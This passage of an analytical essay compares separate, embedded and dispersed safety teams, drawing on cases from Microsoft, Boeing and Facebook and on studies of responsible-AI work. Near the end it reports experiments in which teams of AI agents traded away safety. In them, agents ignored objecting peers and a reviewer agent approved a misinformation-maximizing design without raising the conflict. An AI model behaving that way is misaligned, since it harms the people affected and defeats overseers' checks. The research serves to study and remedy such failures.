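*Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) details what appears to be the same case. The group had 37 members in seven teams across Asia, Europe and North America, and built a web dashboard for a large software company. They used Scrum, a method in which small teams organize their own work while product managers decide which features matter most.

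The consultants attacked the product for two months and reported 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical. A month later they ran a three-day workshop for 23 members of the group. The researchers observed the workshop, studied the group's records, and interviewed 14 of its members and the consultant six to ten months afterwards.

The developers fixed about 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in the two months after the workshop, and eventually almost all of them. They enjoyed the training and said it had made them more aware of attackers, but they could not name any specific change in their daily work when the researchers asked. One team had added a few general reminders to its checklist, such as to consider whether a new feature might create a vulnerability. The researchers found no further discussion of security in the group's records, and no sign that anyone had applied the findings to other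 parts of the product.

This happened mainly because of how the group decided what to work on. Product managers ranked features by their expected business value. Customers could not see security and did not ask for it, so it never appeared on the list. The managers saw it as part of general quality, which self-organizing teams would handle after some training. But the developers got no extra time for it and expected no credit. One said that if they skipped the work, "nobody would notice".

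The vulnerabilities on the consultants' list got attention because they were defects, and the group already had a routine for handling those. Managers tracked the number of defects and wanted it to fall, and the group considered the matter closed once the number was low enough.

Nobody in the group had the job of raising security again. When the researchers asked who was responsible for it, one developer answered, "All of us [are responsible], or not?" Türpe and colleagues note that the group had no "security buddy" like those Microsoft used. The consultant had advocated for security during the workshop, but then he left. He had also taught the developers more about attacks than about designing a product to resist them.

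Poller and colleagues add that the group's members recognized the need for change yet defended the structure that prevented it. The structure let them release features on time, and their managers rewarded them for that.

The study covered one group in one company, and the researchers had no similar group with a permanent adviser for comparison. They could not tell whether the workshop or the release schedule prompted the repairs. Only 42 percent of the members answered the first questionnaire and 33 percent the second. Still, the year of observation revealed problems that a survey of activities would miss. The company would have looked healthy to an assessor with a checklist, who could have recorded a penetration test, a training course and a high repair rate.

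An AI company could easily repeat this pattern. An outside red team might report 50 harmful answers, and the developers might train the model to refuse those 50 requests but plan the next model the same way as the last. To break the pattern, someone responsible for safety has to have a say in what the developers do next month, and the schedule has to include time for safety work.

### Microsoft's later trouble

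The SDL did not prevent every breach. In the summer of 2023, two decades after Gates's email, attackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and read the mail of senior US officials. MeriTalk reported that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was one of them. The attackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge the credentials the service accepted as proof of identity.

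In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major security incidents, reported that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack was preventable and that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft had allowed it to succeed. The board called the company's security culture "inadequate" and said that it required an overhaul (executive summary, quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*).

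Microsoft designed the SDL in the early 2000s to reduce flaws in software that customers would install on their own machines, and these findings do not show that it failed at that. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* describes the review as examining operational and strategic decisions, and guarding a signing key is part of running a service. But the episode does show that a company can have a famous process for building secure products and still neglect other parts of security. An AI developer with excellent pre-launch tests could have its model weights stolen through similar neglect.

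Microsoft responded partly by changing its organization. In May 2024 it announced that it would place deputy chief information security officers in its product teams and tie part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. By September it had appointed deputies for all its engineering divisions. They form a council led by the chief information security officer. These changes were part of the Secure Future Initiative, a security program Microsoft began in November 2023.

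The arrangement resembles JP Morgan Private Bank's use of embedded risk managers. Each division gets a senior person who can argue about priorities, which an adviser assigned to a single product might not have the rank to do. A case where a deputy persuaded a division to postpone a profitable feature would be better evidence that the change has worked than the number of deputies appointed, but such cases are harder to identify.

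### How far the analogy with AI goes

Software security had an advantage that much of AI safety lacks, because engineers understand many of the common flaws. A buffer overrun, for example, happens when a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold. Coding standards help developers avoid it, scanning tools find many of the cases that remain, and testers find others by feeding the program malformed input. Once a developer has corrected the code, another test can confirm that the flaw is gone.

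A central team can write such knowledge down and pass it to thousands of developers who are not security specialists. This is largely why one specialist can serve a hundred or more developers.

Many failures of AI models differ from software bugs. When a model learns to earn its reward through a shortcut, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model, but this may hide the problem, as happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. No tool can scan a model's weights and list its unwanted behaviors the way a code scanner lists suspicious lines. Testers can show that a model misbehaves in some situation, but they cannot test every situation it will meet.

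An AI developer needs to give the training team more than a safety checklist and a weekly hour with an adviser, because its safety specialists have to invent many of the tests, and sometimes the remedies, while the product is being built. The BSIMM staffing ratio of 0.69 per 100 is a poor guide to how many alignment researchers or evaluators a developer needs, because AI safety problems are less well understood than software security problems such as buffer overruns.

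The contrast is only partial, because software security has always involved more than known bugs with known fixes. Lipner and Howard expected that products would always ship with some vulnerabilities and that attackers would invent new methods, so they planned for investigation and repair after release. Threat modeling also works when some flaws have no fix, because the countermeasure can lie outside the faulty part.

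When a company uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails, its engineers may be unable to guarantee that the agent will ignore hostile instructions hidden in a message. But they can list what the agent can reach, assume that it will sometimes obey an attacker, and remove its access to payment records. Software companies have begun to limit the damage from AI-written code in a similar way, without having to prove that the code is sound. BSIMM16 recorded a 12 percent increase in the use of risk rankings to decide where such code is safe to deploy.

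The analogy with software security is strongest for the product around the model. The flaw in Amazon's business assistant, for example, involved a link, and software reviewers know how to restrict links. A deployer can give this work to an ordinary security group with some extra training. The analogy is weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations, and weakest for alignment research, where specialists still disagree about what would count as a successful test.

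Some of Microsoft's organizational habits should still transfer, because they concern people more than bugs. An AI developer can assign an adviser when it plans a training run. It can also have someone outside the training team reexamine worrying results that the team explained away, as Microsoft's reviewers did with dismissed bugs. The final review is harder to copy because it required a product that would barely change for two to six months before release. A developer that keeps training its model until a few days before launch would have nothing stable to review.

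Security reviews and model evaluations also lead to different decisions. A product team can usually fix a buffer overrun and release the product a little later, but there may be no trusted fix for a model that sometimes deceives its users. If there isn't, the company has to restrict the model, withhold it or accept the risk, and evaluators' expertise isn't enough to choose among these options. The company needs to decide who will make that choice before evaluators first find such a problem.

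## How separate safety teams fail

A separate team can write an excellent report on a model, and the company may still launch the model unchanged. Most of the evidence on why this happens comes from responsible-AI teams, which companies set up to deal with fairness, transparency, safety and related concerns in their AI products. Researchers have studied the safety teams of frontier developers much less.

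### What 161 studies can show

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people in companies who do or affect responsible-AI work. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and most of the rest used surveys or workshops. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

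That count is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't show how many companies have it, because Deng and colleagues counted papers that mention the problem. Many of the interviewees were also the specialists themselves, and few specialists in any field think their employer gives them enough support.

Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so the literature is much better at describing what goes wrong than at showing whether a different structure would have prevented it. Most of the studies looked at older kinds of machine learning, and few covered the newest companies and systems. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems.

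### Arriving after the decisions

In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025). The participants built recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or videos a user sees. Every company had a separate fairness team, but that team usually got involved only after the builders had shipped a model for testing with real users. By then the builders were on call to keep the system running, and they put that ahead of fixing fairness problems.

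Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Their account of life inside the companies therefore depends on what people told them. Specialists had good experiences when a product team consulted them while the product was still an idea. More often, the team came to them after training the model, shortly before launch, and everyone had to rush. The red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed were also often the last check before release.

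But a separate team can still be involved early. The legal teams in Yan and colleagues' study were also separate, and they took part from the beginning because the builders needed their approval to use customer data. The builders didn't need similar approval from the fairness teams to start a project.

Some late work is unavoidable. For example, nobody can fully predict how users will respond to a recommender system, so some kinds of unfairness appear only after release. But it is a warning sign if specialists regularly first hear about a product after its builders have chosen the data and trained the model.

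### Reviewing a system they don't know

Reviewers who join in the middle of a project have missed months of discussion. One builder told Yan and colleagues that the fairness team had given feedback on outdated designs. Another sympathized with the team's members but said they asked about abbreviations that the project's documents explained.

Each side had trouble understanding the other. Engineers didn't know some of the terms that colleagues from psychology and communication used, and they wanted clearer explanations of why part of a model might cause bias. Sometimes the advice was sound and the engineers agreed with it, but they had no way to carry it out.

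An early sign of this problem is that reviewers keep commenting on versions the builders have already replaced. Another is that they repeatedly ask for basic documents, which suggests that nobody gave them access.

Separation contributes to this failure, but it also lets a company concentrate its expertise. Deng and colleagues also counted more than 120 papers reporting that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked the knowledge or training for it. In one of the studies they reviewed, users of a fairness toolkit tried to remove bias by deleting the data on each person's sex, although a model can often infer it from other data. In another, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. A central group brings together the few people who would catch such mistakes and lets them check one another's methods. If the company spreads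 them across product teams instead, each may be the only person on their team who knows the subject.

A separate safety team can get better access to a company's systems without a merger. The embedded evaluators Charnock and colleagues describe get such access without joining the developer, as on-site assessors do in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing. A company that can give outsiders this access can also give it to its own safety team.

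### Working on the builders' time and money

According to Deng and colleagues, responsible-AI specialists often have to fit their work into timetables and budgets that model developers or product teams set. When time is short, the specialists test for bias only superficially. Responsible-AI teams are also understaffed. Senior managers tend to give new positions to product and model development, and many studies link the understaffing to burnout.

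Ali and colleagues report that product managers controlled the money and the schedule, so specialists who needed a new dataset or better labels sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for them from its own budget. NASA's safety office at the Johnson Space Center likewise relied partly on the Shuttle program's money.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this pressure at frontier developers, where safety teams may have to narrow an evaluation or approve a model prematurely to meet a launch date. Safety teams can also depend on the rest of the company for computing power, as a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team complained when he resigned in 2024.

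Startups are worse off than large companies. Their staff often recognize the need to test for bias, but a company struggling to survive has few resources to spare for it. Many startups have no dedicated safety team, so having a separate one can't explain why they neglect this work.

A schedule delay is a useful test of who controls the evaluation. If training finishes two weeks late and the evaluators lose those two weeks because the launch date stays fixed, the builders control it, whatever the organization chart shows.

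Moving the specialists into the product team wouldn't necessarily give them more time, and it could damage their careers. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI individually rather than in a team, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. Many volunteers struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews.

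Specialists embedded in product teams often had to express their results in the team's usual measures, such as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). Someone who persuades a team to withdraw a popular but harmful feature will look bad on all three. One of the better arguments for a separate team is that it can promote people for finding serious faults.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

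Most of the builders in Yan and colleagues' study could decide for themselves whether to follow the fairness team's advice. One said they would normally agree to remove a single feature from a model, but that a change requiring a lot of work would need "another broader discussion".

Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations nobody implemented. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the 80 percent would include an auditor who had one recommendation ignored in a long career. Still, auditors without authority can do little when their recommendations are ignored.

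Specialists who can't require a change have to persuade people. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study looked for the person with the most influence on each product team. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. These tactics sometimes worked, but the outcome depended on personal connections and on who happened to care.

Reorganizations then broke up the relationships. An intern at one large company had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what colleagues had learned from earlier projects, so he risked repeating their work. Specialists who had gotten to know a product team could lose their contacts whenever the company reorganized, which some companies did constantly because they believed it made them more flexible.

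Relying on persuasion also makes disagreement personal, because when no procedure requires an answer to a finding, the specialist who keeps raising it can easily seem to be the obstacle. A worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to find a problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Participants said that people from marginalized backgrounds often faced more of this pressure. In Rakova and colleagues' study, volunteers who investigated possible bias sometimes risked their own advancement. Some interviewees left their organizations within about a year of being interviewed, for reasons the paper does not give.

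Embedding Dave in a product team might not have protected him, because his own manager would then have wanted the launch. A specialist on a separate team has a manager outside the product hierarchy, who can take a dispute to the product manager's superiors, but they have to be willing to listen. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem threatens a launch. At a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted a veto over AI systems, so that the decision wouldn't depend on finding a sympathetic vice president.

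Executives may not know they have this problem. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". Yet academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but if product managers had to answer to such teams, more of them would probably have heard of one.

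A chief executive could ask the safety team to name the last finding that added a week of work for a product team. If nobody can name one, either the products are unusually good or the findings have no effect.

### Reviews that turn into form-filling

A company that requires builders to respond to reviewers may still gain little if the builders just fill in a form. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared that their work was becoming a box-checking exercise, largely because they lacked the time to do it properly.

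Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on how American companies responded to antidiscrimination law by building up their human resources departments. The new procedures could convince a court that a company had been diligent, even if it treated its employees no differently. A safety department that exists mainly to show regulators its paperwork could likewise satisfy them without making the company's AI any safer.

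This problem is worse because harm is hard to measure. One specialist who gave fairness tools to engineers found that they wanted to know whether they had to score 80 or 85 percent. The question was reasonable, but it often had no good answer. If the company sets a number anyway, builders may work toward it and stop thinking about the harm.

Lists can have the same effect. Some of Ren and colleagues' red-teamers worked from keyword lists, which can catch a forbidden word but will miss a harmful answer that contains none. Managers should worry when every form is complete but none has led to a design change, an extra test or even a disagreement.

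The case for central review is that it gives a company common standards. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports that six of 12 experts agreed that a company should centralize the management of responsible AI. Eleven favored some mix of central and local work, typically with a central team that sets standards and has overall accountability. Panelist Belona Sonna objected that putting every project through the same checks becomes a disadvantage when a project is complex. The panelists didn't test these opinions, but Sonna's objection fits what practitioners say about forms.

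Forms work better when they lead reviewers to talk with the product team. A few of Ali and colleagues' participants worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and sent sensitive products to a committee. Most of them liked the arrangement. Others thought a checklist would change little by itself but could alert expert reviewers, who would then ask the product team questions that weren't on the list.

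### What changed after the early studies

Rakova and colleagues describe the industry in 2019, and Ali and colleagues describe it in the early 2020s. Deng and colleagues found progress since then. In the early studies, developers often discovered bias by accident or began testing for it after talking with a colleague. Studies since 2023 more often describe regular testing procedures, written policies and people hired for the purpose. At some companies, good documentation now counts toward an employee's performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

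A specialist today is therefore less likely to be a lone volunteer than the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed. Resources and authority have improved less. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still describe large staffing gaps between responsible AI and core development. Review boards that could settle disputes remain rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority. Employees can also tell an interviewer that ethics matters without their company changing anything, so greater awareness is weaker evidence of progress than new staff or new procedures.

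### Separation or low priority?

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) suggests that separation does not cause all these failures, since they can persist where builders do the safety work themselves. It is based on interviews with 26 practitioners, many of them engineers and developers. Twelve reported little or no evaluation of fairness, which often got lower priority than model performance, deadlines and new features. Six described fairness as negotiable and only four as a core value. The dashboard developers whom Türpe and colleagues studied neglected security in much the same way.

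Safety teams seem to lack time and money, and to have their findings ignored, mostly because safety is a low priority. Moving them into the product teams probably wouldn't fix either problem. Outdated feedback and unfamiliar vocabulary come mostly from working apart from the product teams, and daily contact should reduce both. Late involvement can have either cause. Form-filling probably results more from low priority and the difficulty of measuring harm than from where the reviewers sit.

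A separate team is not necessarily easy to ignore. Yan and colleagues' study contrasts legal and fairness teams that were both separate and dealt with the same builders. When the lawyers refused something, one builder said, "it is a clear 'no'", and the builders understood the reasons.

The lawyers had the law behind them, as well as clear guidelines, early involvement and control over data, and 11 interviews can't show which of these mattered most. Yan and colleagues also interviewed only builders, and the fairness teams might have given a different account. But the builders particularly valued the clear guidelines. A safety team with as much authority as the lawyers would still have to tell builders what it would accept.

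Separation and low priority can also reinforce each other, since people are easier to ignore when you seldom meet them. But moving an underfunded safety team into the product groups is a reorganization, so it will break some of the relationships the specialists depend on. They will also still have the same small budget, and they will report to a new manager whose priority is launching products.

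## How dispersed safety responsibility fails

A company can break up its central safety team without dismissing anyone. The specialists move into product teams and do much the same work for new managers, and the company announces that safety is now everyone's job. This can fail in several ways, even if everyone means well. The specialists may be captured, a danger Kaplan and Mikes saw for embedded risk managers. Responsibility can become diffuse, so that each person who notices a problem assumes it is someone else's and leaves it alone. There may also be nobody left who sees the whole system, so dangers that arise from how its parts combine can go unnoticed.

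### Dispersed or embedded

Specialists who are embedded in product teams but still belong to a central team have a manager and colleagues elsewhere who check their methods and compare their findings with those from other products. Dispersed safety staff don't, though the two arrangements are easy to confuse because both put the person who worries about safety among the builders.

The two structures differ in what would happen if the specialist resigned. If the specialist belonged to a central team, someone outside the product team would notice the gap and have to fill it. In a dispersed structure, the product manager could hire someone to build the product instead, and the safety work might stop without anyone deciding to stop it.

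The two best-documented human cases, at Boeing and Facebook, both fall somewhere between these structures.

### Boeing's engineers who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

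The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify new aircraft in the United States, but it lets some of a manufacturer's own employees check compliance on its behalf. At Boeing these employees, called authorized representatives, had to represent the FAA's interests while working for the company whose designs they checked. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

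Democratic staff investigated the program for 18 months and wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They found four instances in which representatives failed to represent the FAA:

- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.
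- Four representatives knew that a test pilot in a simulator had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.
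- One representative knew that Boeing was delivering planes on which a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work, and took no action to inform the FAA.

These people probably kept quiet for different reasons. The committee's staff partly blamed the lack of any requirement to pass such information on, and not all four instances broke FAA rules. Some representatives may have been afraid. In a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A frightened reviewer still sees the problem, and a reporting rule or a protected salary may help them speak up, whereas a captured reviewer has come to see the matter as the builders do and so has nothing to report. The representative who agreed to the description of MCAS in 2013 looks most like a captured reviewer, although the record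 doesn't show what that person was thinking.

Working for a separate organization did not prevent capture either. The committee's staff accused the FAA itself of regulatory capture because its managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a later survey, 56 percent of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service said there was too much external influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety.

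### Changing the managers on paper

In 2021 Boeing separated the management of its representatives from the design engineers and business units, which made that management more centralized. An expert panel required by Congress then spent a year examining Boeing's safety culture and conducted more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, contains the panel's findings.

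The panel found that the change had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing could still punish a representative through salary or the rankings used to decide furloughs. Some interviewees reported that their leaders had begun treating them differently, or that they had received new assignments they hadn't asked for.

Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures the panel reviewed also described the old structure. Boeing seems to have created some managers who existed only on paper, which Katz and Allen had warned about. Company supervisors who influenced the engineers' pay and careers also took part in the yearly audit of their work for the FAA.

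The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing could not give the panel any measurements of whether its changes were working. A company that brings its dispersed specialists under a central team should therefore check, perhaps six months later, who actually assigns their work and who recommends their raises.

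### Nobody with the whole picture

In March 2016 the leaders of the MAX program approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

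Leaving a system out of a manual is easier to defend if the system is weak and rarely acts. The officials could not properly judge the request to omit MCAS without knowing how other engineers had just changed the software, and the committee's staff found that the FAA offices certifying such systems communicated poorly with one another. The staff also concluded that Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

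A company can also lose its view of the whole by scattering a group of experts. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, its human-factors specialists, who study how people operate machines, worked closely together in the Seattle area. The FAA panel called their work on flight decks the gold standard of its time. Their influence then declined because Boeing reorganized, decentralized, downsized and moved its headquarters. The panel did not separate the effects of these changes, so decentralization is only partly to blame. Still, a strong human-factors group might have challenged Boeing's assumption that MAX pilots would handle a malfunction in a system that most of them had never heard of. Boeing's leaders told the panel that they intended to make human factors a stand-alone discipline again.

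Boeing's employees generally preferred to report safety problems to their own managers, and the company did not consistently enter those reports in its safety management system. A manager may fix a local problem quickly, but if the report isn't in the system, nobody will notice that two other factories have the same problem.

Different teams can approve the parts of an AI product separately. One team trains the model, another builds the filter and a third gives the model tools for running programs. The model might have passed its safety tests as a chatbot, and the tools might work as designed, but the combination could still let a stranger delete a customer's files. Somebody has to test the combination, but a dispersed structure may not assign that work to any team.

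### Facebook's Civic Integrity team

In December 2020, a few weeks after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team. The team had about 300 members and worked on risks to elections, including misinformation. Heath's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reported, based on internal memos, that the team's members would join teams in a larger organization called Central Integrity, under vice president Guy Rosen.

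Frances Haugen, who later gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the US securities regulator, had worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team. In an interview described in CBS News' *Whistleblower* (2021), she said that when Facebook broke up the team, she stopped trusting the company to invest enough to keep its service from being dangerous. She told the Senate that the breakup "really felt like a betrayal" and convinced her to seek outside help, according to The Sociable's *Facebook ‘whistleblower’ Haugen felt betrayed by Facebook after it dissolved Civic Integrity* (2021).

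Facebook replied that it was integrating the work into the larger organization, not abandoning it. It also rejected her broader criticism, saying her testimony "just doesn't reflect the company we know" (Fortune, 2021).

The accounts are compatible because Facebook could have kept all 300 people on integrity work and still lost the only group whose managers thought mainly about elections. But the staff moved to another central organization, not into product teams, so the case is weaker evidence against dispersal than the word "dissolved" suggests.

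It is also hard to connect the breakup to any particular harm. Fortune (2021) reported Haugen's allegation that Facebook turned off safeguards too soon after the election, contributing to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Even if she was right, the breakup may not be why Facebook turned them off, since a company that had lost interest in election safety might have done both. The effect on Haugen is clearer, since she says the breakup is why she went outside the company.

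People have had similar arguments about OpenAI's Preparedness team. When a company disperses a safety team, it could settle some of these arguments by publishing who will take over each of the team's duties and reporting a year later how many people still perform them.

### Teams of AI agents

Boeing and Facebook changed many things at once, and their employees had careers to protect, so it is hard to tell how much harm dividing up the work causes by itself. Researchers can study that more directly by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a team of agents that all run on the same model.

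*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a business proposal. Teams using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote more effective proposals than single agents did, but scored 2.92 points lower for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded.

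Some agents in the teams did object, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In a software task, one agent designed a news recommendation method that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The reviewer had already built a more balanced method, but it approved the plan without pointing out the conflict.

The gap varied by model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and a medical task but did not shrink on the news task. OpenAI's GPT models generally showed no such gap, though with GPT-4.1 this was partly because single agents also scored low.

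*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause and tested remedies, using five Claude models. In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

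No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them would bring the average cost to $1,445. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 patients, so at least half of the sepsis cases would go untreated. The agents knew about both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught.

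The researchers compared a single agent that did all the work with a team in which a manager agent split the work into eight parts and assigned each to a coder agent. The coders could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's average safety score was about 59 points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

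Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. The researchers had agents review one another's work, and in some versions told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. They told every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem, whichever part it came from. They also had coders refer safety concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

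Appointing a safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the finished system and gave it permission to change any file. This helped on three of the models, but less consistently on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work and shared with all the coders. This brought teams back to the single agent's level on every model and remained effective in the worst runs.

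The safety lead had no better tools than its colleagues, since all the coders could edit the shared files. When the researchers made everyone responsible, every coder had instructions to fix problems in other coders' parts. So the lead probably helped because the duty belonged to one agent.

### Testing, noticing and repairing

Diffusion of responsibility would explain this result. Srinivasan and colleagues cite John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 research on it among bystanders in emergencies. To look for it among the agents, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record, for each run, whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any agent saw that it was failing patients, and whether any agent then tried to fix it.

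They next used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a difference passes through an intermediate step. They measured how much better each arrangement scored than the ordinary team, averaged across the five models, then adjusted for testing, noticing and repairing to see how much of the advantage remained.

| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team, in points | Advantage left after the adjustment | Share accounted for |
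|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The single agent's advantage in safety score fell from 24.1 points to 18.4 when the researchers adjusted for whether agents tested the program, and to 16.8 when they also adjusted for whether agents noticed it fail. Adding whether agents tried to fix it cut the advantage to 3.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. So runs in which agents did all three ended with similar scores, whether one agent or nine had done the work. Attempted repair mattered most and went with a safety score about 36 points higher, other things being equal.

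The specification kept almost all of its advantage after the adjustment. It did not make agents test more or notice more failures, and the researchers infer that it made them more cautious within their own parts. That would explain why it worked well alongside a lead, who dealt with the whole.

The percentages are less certain than they look. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so they can attribute the differences in score to the arrangements. But they did not assign the testing or the repairs, and runs in which agents made repairs may also have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final score, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The averages also combine models with very different results. The adjustment accounted for 79 percent of the single agent's advantage with Mythos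 Preview but 56 percent with Opus 4.7.

The explanation fits the second software task less well. There the agents built a program that picked 50 of 90 news articles, and they had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, about 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how capable its model is, or from how the same model behaves on another task.

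On average, the safety lead alone raised the news score by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. The specification alone raised it by 5.3 points, and the two together raised it by 8.5, about two-thirds of the single agent's 12.4-point advantage. Testing, noticing and repairing accounted for only 16 percent of that advantage, and that share could also be due to chance. One reason may be that agents rarely noticed the harm, which left the safety lead little to repair. At least one agent noticed a failure in about 7 percent of the ordinary team's runs, compared with 27 percent on the sepsis task.

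Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the consulting tasks with an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, adding the lead alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a specification raised it further. For most of the newer models, the gap between the team and the single agent was smaller to begin with.

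### From agents to employees

These results apply most directly to companies that use teams of AI agents to write software or prepare reports. Such a company should test the whole team, because a good result from one agent doesn't show that a team of nine will behave as well. It should also make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product, and define in writing what safety means for it before dividing up the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the earlier study found little or no gap with GPT models, so a company using another developer's model should first check whether that model has the problem.

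The experiment is only suggestive for human teams, because people have careers, pay and loyalties that affect what they do. But the agents had none of these, and their teams still neglected the safety of the whole. Dividing up the work seems to be enough to cause the problem, at least among these agents, without any of the pressure that Boeing's representatives described. The human developers whom Türpe and colleagues studied were similarly vague about who was responsible for security.

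The remedy may be harder to transfer to human teams than the diagnosis. The safety lead was an agent, so its colleagues didn't resent it for changing their code and it had no raise at stake. A human lead with the same duties could be overruled, isolated or captured. Few companies would let a safety specialist rewrite any part of a product without asking, and doing so could introduce new faults. Human engineers also talk to one another informally, which the coder agents in the ordinary team could not do, so the problem may be less severe in human teams from the start.

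### What builders do well

The best argument for dispersal is that builders can act sooner on problems they own, because they notice faults as they work and can fix them without explaining them to another department. Aviation regulators around the world delegate checks to manufacturers' employees because those employees know the product. At Boeing, a representative asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, almost three years before the first crash. Being close to the work helped Boeing's employees find the danger early, but they had no way to make anyone act on it.

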